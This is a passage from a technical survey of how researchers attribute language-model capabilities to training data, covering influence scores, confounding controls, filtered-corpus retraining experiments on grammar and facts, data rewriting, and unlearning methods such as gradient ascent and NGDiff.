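The factual test used relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model had to choose the right answer from an average of about 32 candidates, and a fact counted as learned only if the model got it right in three different wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues limited the analysis to facts whose two names appear together at least ten times in the corpus. For each fact the full model had learned, they then removed every sentence they could find that contained both names. They also removed sentences with just one of the names, unless that name was very common.

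This made surprisingly little difference. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, from 18.8% to 15.1%, for the model trained on general text, and by 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%, for the Wikipedia model. These net losses combine larger losses with some gains. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 supported facts right, and the filtered one got 261 of these wrong. Its overall accuracy implies that it also got about 160 facts right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to interference between answers. For example, once "Warsaw" is removed from the corpus, it no longer competes with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the gains and losses could also be noise, because they trained each model only once.

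Even so, the filtered model reproduced about 60% of the facts whose supporting sentences the filter was meant to remove. The filter may have missed sentences that used a different name for something, and the model could probably produce some correct answers based on related facts or on how common each answer is. This makes it hard to attribute the model's recall of a particular fact to the sentences that state it.

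Among the ten top-ranked sentences for each Wikipedia fact, 66% named only one of the two things in the fact and 19% named both. This ratio isn't very surprising, since sentences with one name are much more common than those with both. The sentences with one name could help the model by making the right answer seem more likely in general, as the passage about the other Alemayehu could.

Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%, though most of them overlap with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues blame normalisation, which divides each gradient by its own magnitude. Suppose that every token adds a vector of equal magnitude to the gradient, at right angles to the others. After normalisation, a one-token name has a weight of 1/√4, or 0.5, in a sentence of 4 tokens, but only 1/√40, or about 0.16, in a sentence of 40. When Chang and colleagues left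 out normalisation, however, long, irrelevant passages often rose to the top. Text length can therefore distort a ranking in either direction, depending on how a researcher computes the scores.

All these models are small and share one architecture, so the percentages may not carry over to models like Olmo 3. But the test was unusually favourable to influence methods, because the researchers chose properties they could isolate in particular sentences. There is no equivalent way to mark every sentence that might teach social reasoning.

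### Counting words in the corpus

Researchers can count how often the relevant words occur in the training data instead of computing gradients. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi and others, 2022) found that models were better at arithmetic with numbers that occur more often in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and others, 2023) found that accuracy on factual questions was strongly correlated with how often the names in the question and answer occur together.

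These correlations may also be confounded. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to calculate with. Famous people and places appear in many kinds of text, and a model would guess the answers to some questions about them anyway. A high count could therefore cause good performance or just indicate an easy question.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar and others (2023) used causal inference to estimate the effect of such counts from existing data, without retraining, and concluded that the counts influence what models predict. In this kind of analysis, researchers specify which other factors could affect both the count and the prediction, then adjust for them. The result is much better evidence than a raw correlation, but a factor that the researchers didn't think of or couldn't measure can still bias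 it.

The number of mentions can affect average accuracy even though filtering caused only small losses. More mentions can make a model more likely to learn a fact, but a model without them can still get the answer in another way. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite two retraining studies from 2026, by Nadkarni and others and by Cohen and others, in which removing or anonymising names suppressed the learning of facts. But Nadkarni and others found that removing sentences with both names didn't fully explain how models learn facts.

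Word counts also can't distinguish a sentence that states a relationship from one in which two names happen to appear together. Influence scores at least depend on how the trained model processes a sentence. But the Wikipedia results show that a sentence with one name and no stated relationship can still rank highly.

### Controls for confounding

No single control rules out every alternative explanation, so which controls are useful depends on what a researcher wants to claim. The first two below are the easiest to add to an existing ranking.

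#### Keyword search

BM25 ranks documents only by the words they share with the query, without using the model. If it returns mostly the same documents as an influence method, the researcher has no evidence that the influence scores detected anything beyond shared words. If the two lists overlap little, shared words cannot explain most of the influence ranking.

For reflexives, Sindlinger and colleagues got 100% precision with BM25. The two test sentences differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", so searching for that word is enough to find sentences with the pattern. BM25 did about as well as the best influence method on the question pattern and worse on the other patterns and on facts. An influence method that does no better than BM25 may still be right about which documents influenced the model, since documents that teach a skill often use its vocabulary. BM25 is little help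 in detecting shared format, because two quizzes on unrelated subjects may have hardly any distinctive words in common.

#### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that are almost identical, one correct and one incorrect. Researchers subtract a document's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one:

contrast = influence on correct sentence − influence on incorrect sentence

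Suppose document A has an influence of 0.90 on the correct sentence and 0.88 on the incorrect one, while document B has influences of 0.30 and 0.10. An ordinary ranking puts A first, but subtracting the second score from the first gives a contrast of only 0.02 for A and 0.20 for B. Most of A's influence comes from features that the two sentences share, such as topic, length and general structure, and the subtraction removes these as explanations.

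If the behaviour measure is log-probability, the contrast exactly equals the influence on the margin between the sentences, because the influence formula is linear in the query gradient. This equality is not exact for the normalised scores that Sindlinger and colleagues used. They found the contrast essential for finding sentences with reflexives and with the negation pattern. For the other properties, ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results.

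The control can't separate features that differ between the two sentences in a pair. A document that makes "himself" more likely everywhere will have a positive contrast for "The boy hurt himself", even if it teaches the model nothing about agreement. Adding the reversed pair, "The girl hurt herself" and "The girl hurt himself", helps because such a document would have a contrast of perhaps 0.2 on the first pair and −0.2 on the second, for an average of zero. Clean pairs are much harder to write for social reasoning, because the right and wrong answers to a social question usually differ in several ways.

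#### Random sets matched on topic or format

To test a claim about topic, a researcher can draw random documents that have the same mix of formats and lengths as the suspected documents but are about other subjects. If these have similar scores, topic isn't responsible. To test a claim about format, the researcher can draw documents on the same subjects in other formats. In the quiz example, quizzes on other subjects would have the same scores as the quizzes about manners, and documents about manners in other formats would have scores of 0.

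Comparing the top documents with a random sample of the corpus is not enough to separate topic from format. Ruis and colleagues found ten times as many pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, near the top of their mathematical rankings as expected by chance, and twice as many from other sources of code. But StackExchange pages combine technical subjects with a format in which people explain answers to questions. Comparing them with the network's pages about cooking or gardening would show whether the format alone is enough to rank a page highly. StackExchange pages were similarly overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, so the result also doesn't show that they are helpful on average.

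Documents at the top of a ranking will score higher than random ones even if the scores are pure noise, because the researcher selected them for their scores. The comparison has to avoid this selection bias. One way is to choose the top documents using half of the queries and compare their scores on the other half. Another is to compare whole categories, such as all quizzes about manners with all quizzes about other subjects.

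The corpus also has to contain the right combinations of topic, format and wording. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, the worked examples were the only family of documents in the test's format, so there was no matching set without worked solutions to compare them with.

#### Rewritten queries

Researchers can also change the query and keep the documents fixed. If a document ranks highly for one wording of a question but not for others with the same meaning, its influence probably comes from the wording. Grosse and colleagues translated two queries into Korean and Turkish and recalculated the influence of the ten English sequences that had ranked highest for the original queries. In the smallest model, these sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size, so shared English wording can't fully explain it in the larger models.

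They also varied the documents. They invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff and had the model predict his name. Reworded training sentences kept their influence as long as his name came after the description. When his name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. A person who saw a sentence with the name first in a list of results would naturally assume that it ranked there because it stated the fact.

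The clearest test is to vary format and content separately. A researcher could ask the same social question as a multiple-choice item and as an open question, then ask an unrelated question in both formats. If the document rankings for the two versions of the social question are more alike than those for the two multiple-choice questions, content affects the rankings more than format does. The control questions by Ruis and colleagues cover part of this design, because they look like mathematical questions but require no reasoning.

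#### Right and wrong answers

Documents can help a model produce the right *type* of answer without helping it choose the correct one. A page full of city names, for example, could make every city more likely as the answer to a question about where someone died. Researchers can detect this by ranking documents separately for the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If the same documents are at the top of both rankings, they probably explain the type of answer and not its correctness.

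For 1,592 questions that their model got wrong, Chang and colleagues ranked passages by their influence on the wrong answer. For 28.5% of these questions, the top ten included a passage that stated the model's answer. Many of the answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the reference answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "comedian" and the model's answer was "actor", but he is both. In most of the other cases, the top passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model's answers were guesses based on partial information.

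However, models tend to get common facts right and rare ones wrong, so any difference between the rankings for right and wrong answers may reflect how common the facts are. A fair comparison would use facts that occur about equally often. Sindlinger and colleagues use a stricter rule, keeping only items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong. This ties the analysis more closely to the removed data, but it leaves only 261 of 3,221 Wikipedia facts, and some of those answers may have changed merely because the two training runs differed.

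#### Concepts instead of answers

The last control changes the behaviour measure. An answer's log-probability depends on all its incidental details, so *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures a concept inside the model instead. It starts with a vector v that represents a trait such as "evil" in the model's activations, the numbers that a layer computes while processing a text. The behaviour measure is then v · a(x), where a(x) is the activation vector for a test input x. Its gradient replaces the ordinary query gradient in the influence formula, which is otherwise unchanged.

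In one example, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. The training examples with the highest ordinary influence scores were about legal terms, tax relief and food. Those with the highest scores for the "evil" concept were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Scoring by concept therefore helps rule out that the top documents merely match incidental details of one response.

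Kowal and colleagues also tested the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmful or wrong. Removing the examples with the highest concept scores reduced the unwanted traits more than removing those with the highest ordinary scores. The results were less clear on a real set of conversations, where the aim was to keep the safest examples. The concept method did better than ordinary influence when they kept more than 10% of the data, but slightly worse, within the margin of error, when they kept very little. The best method was a much simpler filter that only measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It needs no gradients and was about 20 times faster.

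These experiments concern fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a pretraining corpus. The method also moves part of the confounding problem into the choice of vector. If researchers find a direction for social reasoning by comparing quizzes about social situations with ordinary prose, the direction may represent quizzes as much as social reasoning. To avoid this, they would need to build the direction from examples that differ in social content but have the same format.

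## Deleting the data and training again

Retraining a model without a set of documents directly tests whether it needed them, but this is too expensive to do often with a model the size of Olmo 3. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small models learning English grammar. Grammar suits these experiments because linguists can identify fairly precisely which sentences contain a given pattern.

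### Designing the experiment

Researchers first need a rule for which text to delete, and the rule will miss some of the text it should catch. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied a rare English construction in which an article and an adjective come before a number, as in "a beautiful five days". They wrote a search pattern that found 2,448 instances among 11.5 million utterances. To see how many it missed, they ran a much looser search and sorted the results by hand. In the final batch, the pattern had caught 17 of 18 genuine instances.

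At that rate, it missed about 144 instances in the whole corpus. But 18 is a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate extends down to about 73%, which would mean about 900 missed instances. To test how much missed instances could matter, Misra and Mahowald changed 300 of the instances in the full corpus to an ungrammatical order, such as "a five beautiful days". If 300 examples could teach a construction, the model should have learned the ungrammatical one. Their conclusions didn't change, although this doesn't rule out that 900 could have an effect.

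A stricter filter misses fewer relevant examples but deletes more irrelevant text. Patil and others (2024) accepted this drawback when they wrote filters for 15 grammatical patterns in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. If a model still learns a skill after such filtering, the result is more convincing because few relevant examples can remain, but if it doesn't, the loss of irrelevant text might be partly responsible.

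A filter can also be narrow by design. Three of these 15 filters delete a pattern only when it contains words from the test. For example, the filter for "those" agreeing with a plural noun keeps "those products", because "products" isn't among the 450 nouns in the test. A model that passes the test after this kind of filtering has generalised to new words, but it may have seen many examples of the pattern with other words.

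Deleting text also makes the corpus smaller. Misra and Mahowald repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Dai and colleagues left the corpus smaller and deleted an equal number of other sentences for comparison. In both approaches, the remaining text takes up a larger share of the corpus, which can have side effects.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues may have run into such a side effect in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026). They trained models on 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech and simple stories, to see whether the models could learn grammar that children pick up from very few examples. For each size, they made one corpus with all the direct examples their filter could find removed, and another with the same number of sentences but with examples put back at the natural rate. One of their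 tests concerned "wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" There were no direct examples of this rule to remove, yet transformers (the usual type of language model) scored 9 to 13 points higher on it when trained on the filtered corpora. Yang and colleagues suggest that the filter removed so many other questions that "wanna" appeared in a larger share of those that remained. Some of the difference could be noise, since the scores varied widely between runs.

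What a drop in accuracy shows depends on which sentences are deleted for comparison. If the suspected sentences are unusually long, deleting them removes more text than deleting the same number of random sentences. Dai and colleagues therefore paired each suspected sentence with a random one of the same length and similar average word frequency. A larger drop than in this control shows that it matters which sentences are missing, but not which of their features matters.

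A single run per condition can be misleading. Dai and colleagues trained five models on the same corpus from different starting parameters, and the models' accuracy on one pattern had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. The difference between two such models therefore has a standard deviation of about 12 points, even with no data deleted. On another pattern the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, so one run per condition could be enough to detect a drop of 3 or 4 points. Researchers can't tell how many runs they need until they have trained a few models on the unchanged corpus.

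Dai and colleagues also gave each retrained model the same starting parameters and text order as the original model. This should cancel some of the noise, but for most patterns it made little difference. Their five original models were all trained on the text in the same order, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the order matters.

The researchers should also decide in advance what score counts as losing the capability. "Above chance" is a poor threshold. In one test, Yang and colleagues checked whether models know which verb to move to the front of a question, as in "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Their smallest transformers, when trained without direct examples, chose the grammatical sentence 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is statistically significant because the test has 1,500 pairs of sentences, but a model that is wrong 44% of the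 time hardly knows the rule. Models trained with direct examples scored 55.0%, so there was almost no capability to lose. By comparison, GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the benchmark.

Researchers can't tell from a score measured straight after training how easily the capability could return. They can test this by training the filtered model further on relevant text and recording how much it needs to regain the capability. A quick recovery may mean that the model already had most of what it needed, or that the skill is easy to learn, so it helps to compare the recovery with how fast the same model learns a different subject of similar difficulty.

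### Grammar with the examples removed

Patil and others deleted the direct examples of one pattern at a time and trained models on the rest. Accuracy generally fell only modestly, so the models must have learned the patterns largely from what linguists call indirect evidence, which is text that helps a learner acquire a pattern without containing an instance of it.

Misra and Mahowald found a larger drop for their rare construction. To pass an item in their test, a model had to prefer a phrase such as "a beautiful five days" to four corrupted versions, one with the words in the wrong order and three with a word missing. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses in a row. But all four comparisons involve the same correct phrase,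 so a model that scored the five phrases at random would pass 20% of the time. The models trained without the construction kept about 54% of the full-corpus models' advantage over chance if chance is 20%, and about 64% if it is 6.25%.

They also checked whether the models would learn any odd word order equally well. They replaced the construction throughout the corpus with a scrambled one, as in "five beautiful a days", and trained new models. The new models saw the scrambled construction more than 2,000 times but passed only 37% of the tests of it. They passed about 43% of the tests of the real construction, which they had not seen except for any instances the search missed. Evidently, something else in the corpus supported the real construction.

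Misra and Mahowald suspected that the model was learning from phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single unit. Removing these and related constructions made unseen instances of "a beautiful five days" 36.5% less likely on average, and the loss of an equal amount of other text couldn't explain the effect. The related constructions mattered mostly when the corpus contained no direct examples. This result resembles the A/B corpus, except that each kind of text only partly replaced the other.

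Direct examples made no consistent difference to Yang and colleagues' transformers. After training on 50 million words, the models scored 65.1% on reflexives, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", without direct examples and 62.1% with them. On the question rule, they scored 53.8% without and 54.1% with. The reflexive scores are some evidence that the models learned about reflexives from other text. The question scores provide little evidence, because neither group of models had learned the rule.

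Oba and others (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They added sentences with invented words to the training data and varied how directly these sentences showed each word's grammar. The models generalised weakly, and for some patterns they failed even when the added sentences had the same structure as the test sentences and differed only in the words around the invented one.

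These results are compatible with the filtering studies. Oba and others tested whether adding a few sentences is sufficient to teach a model the grammar of a new word, while the filtering studies deleted direct examples of a pattern to test whether they are necessary when millions of other sentences remain. A model could need thousands of indirect examples to learn a pattern. Adding a few would then not be enough, and deleting the direct examples would do little harm.

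### Removing the most influential indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald could only test kinds of indirect evidence that they had already thought of. Dai and colleagues used influence scores to find it without a prior theory, in five steps:

1. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.
2. For each of the 15 patterns that Patil and others studied, they scored every training sentence by its influence on a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs.
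3. They set aside the sentences that matched the filter for direct examples, and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest. This is about 2.5% of the corpus.
4. They deleted these sentences, trained the model again from scratch, and tested it on pairs that they had not used for scoring.
5. They did the same with several control groups of 60,000 sentences each.

As controls, Dai and colleagues deleted the matched random sentences and, separately, the sentences with the highest BM25 scores for the words in the test pairs. For the five patterns with enough direct examples, they also deleted a random 60,000 of those examples.

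Removing the influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones for all 15 patterns, in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for the five patterns that have all the comparisons and for four others.

| Example of the pattern | Full corpus | Random removed | Influential indirect removed | Direct removed |
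|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman (not "women") cleans the park | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 92.3 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't (not "don't") appear | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 |
| The sons are insulted (not "smiled") by Tina | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (not "suffers") | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| No man has revealed more than (not "at least") 5 forks | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 71.3 |
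| Carl cures those (not "that") horses | 94.1 | 94.2 | 85.6 | not tested |
| Only (not "even") Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | not tested |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (not "criticized Karen") | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | not tested |
| Should I ever join? (not "I should ever join") | 31.0 | 33.0 | 3.7 | not tested |

Removing the sentences with the most shared vocabulary usually lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones, so shared vocabulary alone can't explain the drops. The effects were also specific to each pattern, which suggests the influential sentences weren't just good for learning English in general. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original models, while removing another pattern's evidence lowered it by a median of 0.3 points.

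The influential sentences often contained part of the structure that the filters detect. For the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the influential sentences met the filters' structural conditions 1.3 to 62 times as often as the random sentences did, with a median of 4.7. For example, one test pair required the model to match "themselves" to a plural subject despite another noun in between. An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It links "themselves" to a plural subject but has no relative clause, so the filter didn't count it as a direct example.

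Direct examples made up at most 34% of any pattern's 60,000 most influential sentences, and usually much less. They were far more common at the top of the ranking. For the pattern that allows "There aren't many lights" but not "There aren't all lights", they were 90% of the top 100 sentences and 15% of the top 60,000. Anyone who read only the top 100 would have thought the model relied almost entirely on direct examples.

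#### Why removing direct examples did less harm

Dai and colleagues compared the two kinds of deletion for five patterns, and in all five, removing 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing the 60,000 most influential indirect ones. This doesn't show that an average indirect sentence is more useful than an average direct one, because the indirect sentences were chosen for their influence from over 1.9 million, while the direct ones were a random sample. A fairer test would remove the most influential direct examples.

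In some cases, most of the direct examples also stayed in the corpus. For the sentence about a sketch of lights, the deleted sample contained only 13% of the direct examples, and accuracy hardly changed. For the sentence about boys and Natalie, the sample contained 87% of them, and accuracy was 7.4 points lower than after random removal. That is still a smaller effect than the 12.3 points for indirect evidence, but the gap is much smaller than the first case would suggest.

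#### Contribution and necessity

The experiment is strong evidence that the indirect sentences contributed to the models' capabilities. The models trained with and without these sentences had the same starting parameters and the same number of training sentences, and the drop appeared in every comparison. The experiment is weaker evidence that the models needed the indirect sentences to have those capabilities.

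For most patterns, the retrained models still performed well above chance. How many capabilities they lost depends on the threshold for counting a capability as present. At a threshold of 70%, the original models had 12 of the 15 capabilities on average, and removing the indirect evidence eliminated five of them. At 60%, the models lost three of 12, and at 80% they lost two of eight. Dai and colleagues set no threshold, and their question didn't require one.

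The largest drop is also hard to describe as the loss of a capability. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The original models scored 55.4% on the pattern in "It's herself who Karen criticized", so they had barely learned it. After removal they scored 6.3%, which shows a strong preference for the ungrammatical sentence. The deleted sentences may have been counteracting some other tendency, such as a preference for a more common word order. Dai and colleagues note that for poorly learned patterns, removal may only shift preferences related to the sentence templates in the test. Drops were generally larger for patterns that the original models had learned less well, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

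The measured effect also depends on how many sentences are deleted. For two of the patterns, Dai and colleagues also tried removing 20,000 sentences instead of 60,000. The extra drop was 5.4 points instead of 8.6 for one and 1.9 instead of 3.2 for the other. The first 20,000 sentences accounted for about 60% of the effect in both cases, and removing more than 60,000 might have lowered accuracy further. A model that can still handle a pattern after 60,000 sentences are removed may therefore depend on indirect evidence as a whole. The direct examples also remained in the training data, and nobody has yet removed both kinds together for these patterns.

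This kind of test requires a lot of compute even for tiny models. Training all 275 models took about 5,700 GPU-hours, roughly 30 times as many as computing the influence scores.

### Code, facts and hazardous biology

Aryabumi and others (2024) compared pretraining with and without code in *To Code, or Not To Code?* Including code improved performance on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, so a model that would have scored 50% without code might have scored about 54% with it. Code clearly contributed, but models without it could still do most of what the tests measured. The comparison also depends on what text replaces the code, because poor replacement text makes the code look more valuable than it is.

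Sindlinger and colleagues found that a model can often produce the right answer about a fact even after a filter has removed the sentences that name both parts of it. Removing a whole subject leaves less text that can substitute for the deleted sentences.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and others (2025) filtered a pretraining corpus to remove text about biology that could help someone cause harm, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the hazardous subjects, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated capabilities. The models also substantially resisted relearning the removed knowledge when trained on text about it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They resisted far more than models whose developers had added safeguards after pretraining.

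This is much closer to evidence of necessity than a modest drop in accuracy. Training the same way without the deleted text produced models that lacked the knowledge, and a moderate amount of new training didn't fully restore it. The deleted text was necessary for the models to know the material, but the filtered models could still understand and use hazardous information that appeared in their prompt. A developer worried about what users can do with a model, especially one that can search the web, therefore needs other safeguards as well.

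The difference between these results probably comes from the number of substitutes. Almost any English text gives some evidence about subject-verb agreement. Specialised technical knowledge appears in far fewer documents, and a model can't easily work it out from the rest. The worked examples in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment had no full substitute either. Where social reasoning falls between these cases is an empirical question.

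### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Researchers can also change, rather than delete, the training examples that an influence method selects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three interventions on the same examples. The examples were fine-tuning data, each an instruction paired with a response. The behaviour studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

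Luo and colleagues computed influence scores for four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They selected the 2.5% of examples that should encourage abstention most and the 2.5% that should discourage it most. One example that was supposed to encourage abstention asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response said that a fictional character doesn't have one to provide. They then trained the models again after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or keeping their instructions but replacing their responses with ones that either declined to answer or encouraged the model to answer. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples.

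Deleting and upweighting had weak, unstable effects, and sometimes moved abstention in the opposite direction to what the scores predicted. Other weights didn't produce a consistent trend either. Rewriting the responses moved abstention much more, in the intended directions, and more than rewriting random examples did. Luo and colleagues found the same contrast in a second test, on refusing unsafe requests.

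These results are useful to a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour. The scores identified instructions for which a new response had an unusually large effect, even though they did not reliably predict the effect of deleting the original examples. But the rewriting results provide little evidence about where the original behaviour came from. Replacing the answer to an ordinary question with an abstention adds a new example of that behaviour to the data. If the model then abstains more, the new response caused the increase, and the original response may not have contributed to abstention at all.

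Deleting examples and retraining is the relevant test of a claim about where a capability came from. In this study, deletion gave little support to the rankings, possibly in part because other examples, or pretraining itself, had already taught the models when to abstain. Upweighting is closest to what an influence score estimates, so its failure is more direct evidence that the scores were inaccurate over a full fine-tuning run.

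### From small models to large ones

Most removal experiments use models much smaller than the ones people want to know about. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how well data effects carry over from small models to larger ones. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten corpora, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers alone. Then they checked whether the corpora that gave a small model a low loss on a test also gave the largest model a low loss on it.

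The agreement was usually close. The second-smallest model described has 57 million parameters and trains with 175 times less computation than the largest. On four of the six tests, its loss accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the largest model's loss across corpora. The figure was 89% on a fifth test and 65% on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The 40-million-parameter model predicted the largest model's loss less well on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Agreement on a test's average loss didn't guarantee agreement on individual questions. On many SQuAD questions, the small and large models' losses were only weakly related.

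The ten corpora differed greatly, which makes agreement easier. A small model can show that books are better training data than scientific papers for predicting how a story ends, yet be unable to rank two web corpora that differ in only 2.5% of their pages. The largest model in the study is also about one-fortieth the size of the larger Olmo 3.

Khaddaj and colleagues found that a small model's loss could predict a larger model's loss even on tests where the small model's accuracy was no better than guessing. An experiment on a small model can therefore show that some data contribute to a skill that only the larger model has. It can't show that the data are necessary, because deleting them can't remove a skill the small model never had. Testing necessity requires a model large enough to acquire the skill.

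Larger models may also learn from substitutes that smaller ones do not. Dai and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues' finding that the most influential text for larger models tends to share less wording with the query. If a large model can learn the same skill from a wider range of text, deleting one kind will harm it less, and a small model's results would overstate how much the large model needs that kind.

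### From one corpus to another

The effect of removing text also depends on what text remains. Yang and colleagues' transformers scored 75.2% on the "wanna" test when trained on 50 million words of mostly speech and simple stories, but only 51.4%, about the same as guessing, when trained on the same number of words from Wikipedia. In a Wikipedia corpus of 100 million words, only 0.011% of sentences contained "wanna". Deleting transcribed conversations would probably do little harm to this skill if the corpus also had plenty of film subtitles, but it could do a lot of harm if the rest of the corpus were encyclopedia articles.

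The direction of the difference can also vary between skills. The same Wikipedia models did better than the speech models on the question rule, 58.7% to 54.1%, though neither did well. Researchers therefore can't expect a single ranking of corpora by how many substitutes they contain to hold for every capability. Dai and colleagues' results also come from a single Wikipedia corpus, and some of the sentences that mattered most there might hardly matter in a corpus that also contained novels, subtitles and forum posts.

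## Unlearning as a cheaper test

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on a chosen set of documents, called the forget set. Researchers use it in place of retraining because it takes far less computation. For example, 2,000 Olmo 3 documents of average length contain about 3 million tokens, so one pass over them covers about one two-millionth of the pretraining mix. Even if the researcher also trains on a hundred times as much other text to protect the model's remaining abilities, the test takes about one twenty-thousandth of pretraining's computation.

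Developers mostly want unlearning for purposes other than attribution, such as removing private or dangerous text, and may be satisfied if the model stops producing that text. An attribution test requires the unlearned model to resemble one trained from scratch without the forget set, because the test's conclusion is about that retrained model.

### How unlearning works

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, the opposite of what ordinary training does.

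Suppose the model that learned the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 has to unlearn the 10 by gradient ascent. Its estimate starts at 4, where the gradient for 10 is −6, so a step of size 0.1 moves the estimate to 3.4. The next three steps take it to 2.74, 2.01 and 1.22. Training without the 10 would have given 2.5, so gradient ascent passes the right answer during the third step. It keeps going because the loss on 10 has no maximum, and each step is larger than the one before.

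Researchers therefore usually add a retention term, which also trains the model on other text, called the retain set. The simplest version, gradient difference, subtracts the forget gradient from the retain gradient and moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the result. In the example, the retain gradient is θ − 2.5 and the forget gradient is θ − 10. Their difference is 7.5 for every value of θ, so the estimate still keeps decreasing after it passes 2.5.

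Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, proposed dividing each gradient by its own length first, so that neither overwhelms the other. They call this normalised gradient difference, or NGDiff. If r is the retain gradient and f the forget gradient, the parameters move against

d = r/‖r‖ − f/‖f‖

Let s be the cosine of the angle between r and f. Then r · d = ‖r‖(1 − s) ≥ 0 and f · d = −‖f‖(1 − s) ≤ 0. A small enough step therefore lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Bu and colleagues choose the step size by measuring the retain loss a little ahead of and behind the current parameters, fitting a parabola and going to its lowest point.

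In the example, d is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the lowest point of the parabola is at 2.5, so NGDiff reaches the retrained answer in one step. This works only because the model has a single parameter, so minimising the retain loss along a line is the same as retraining. The same result is not guaranteed for a network with billions of parameters and a retain set that is a small sample of the corpus.

Researchers can further reduce the computing resources that unlearning requires by using low-rank adapters. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. A rank-8 adapter leaves them frozen and adds the product of a 4,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,000 matrix, so the researcher trains only 64,000 numbers. Subtracting the adapter would restore the original weights and completely undo the unlearning.

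The researcher also has to decide when to stop unlearning. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) cut each forget-set text into short pieces and shuffle them. They stop when the unlearned model's perplexity on the intact text reaches the original model's perplexity on the shuffled version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

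This rule is convenient because it doesn't require similar text that the model has never seen, but it probably causes too much unlearning. When Zhao and colleagues unlearned Wikipedia's mathematics articles, the perplexity on such articles rose from 5.6 to 28.1. A model trained without those articles would still know English, and a good deal of mathematics from other sources, so it would surely predict the articles better than shuffled fragments.

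### Attribution by unlearning

Zhao and colleagues used unlearning to estimate what 48 slices of pretraining data, such as books, Python code and physics papers, contribute to Llama 2 7B. For each slice, they ran gradient ascent on 2,000 texts until the model got worse at predicting other text, then trained it on other text until it recovered. They repeated both steps until they reached a stopping point, then tested the model on 31 benchmarks. Unlearning books, GitHub code or shell scripts harmed the widest range of capabilities. Algorithms and mathematical text were important for mathematical reasoning.

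The experiment has a basic problem as evidence about Llama 2's training because it did not use that model's corpus. Meta has not published the corpus, so Zhao and colleagues used an imitation of the first Llama's corpus and had GPT-4 write extra examples for the rarer kinds of algorithm. Llama 2 cannot have learned anything from examples written for this study, so any harm from unlearning them isn't the effect of removing them from its training data.

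The damage was also broad. The table shows accuracy on five benchmarks before unlearning, and its range after unlearning any one of eight kinds of algorithm.

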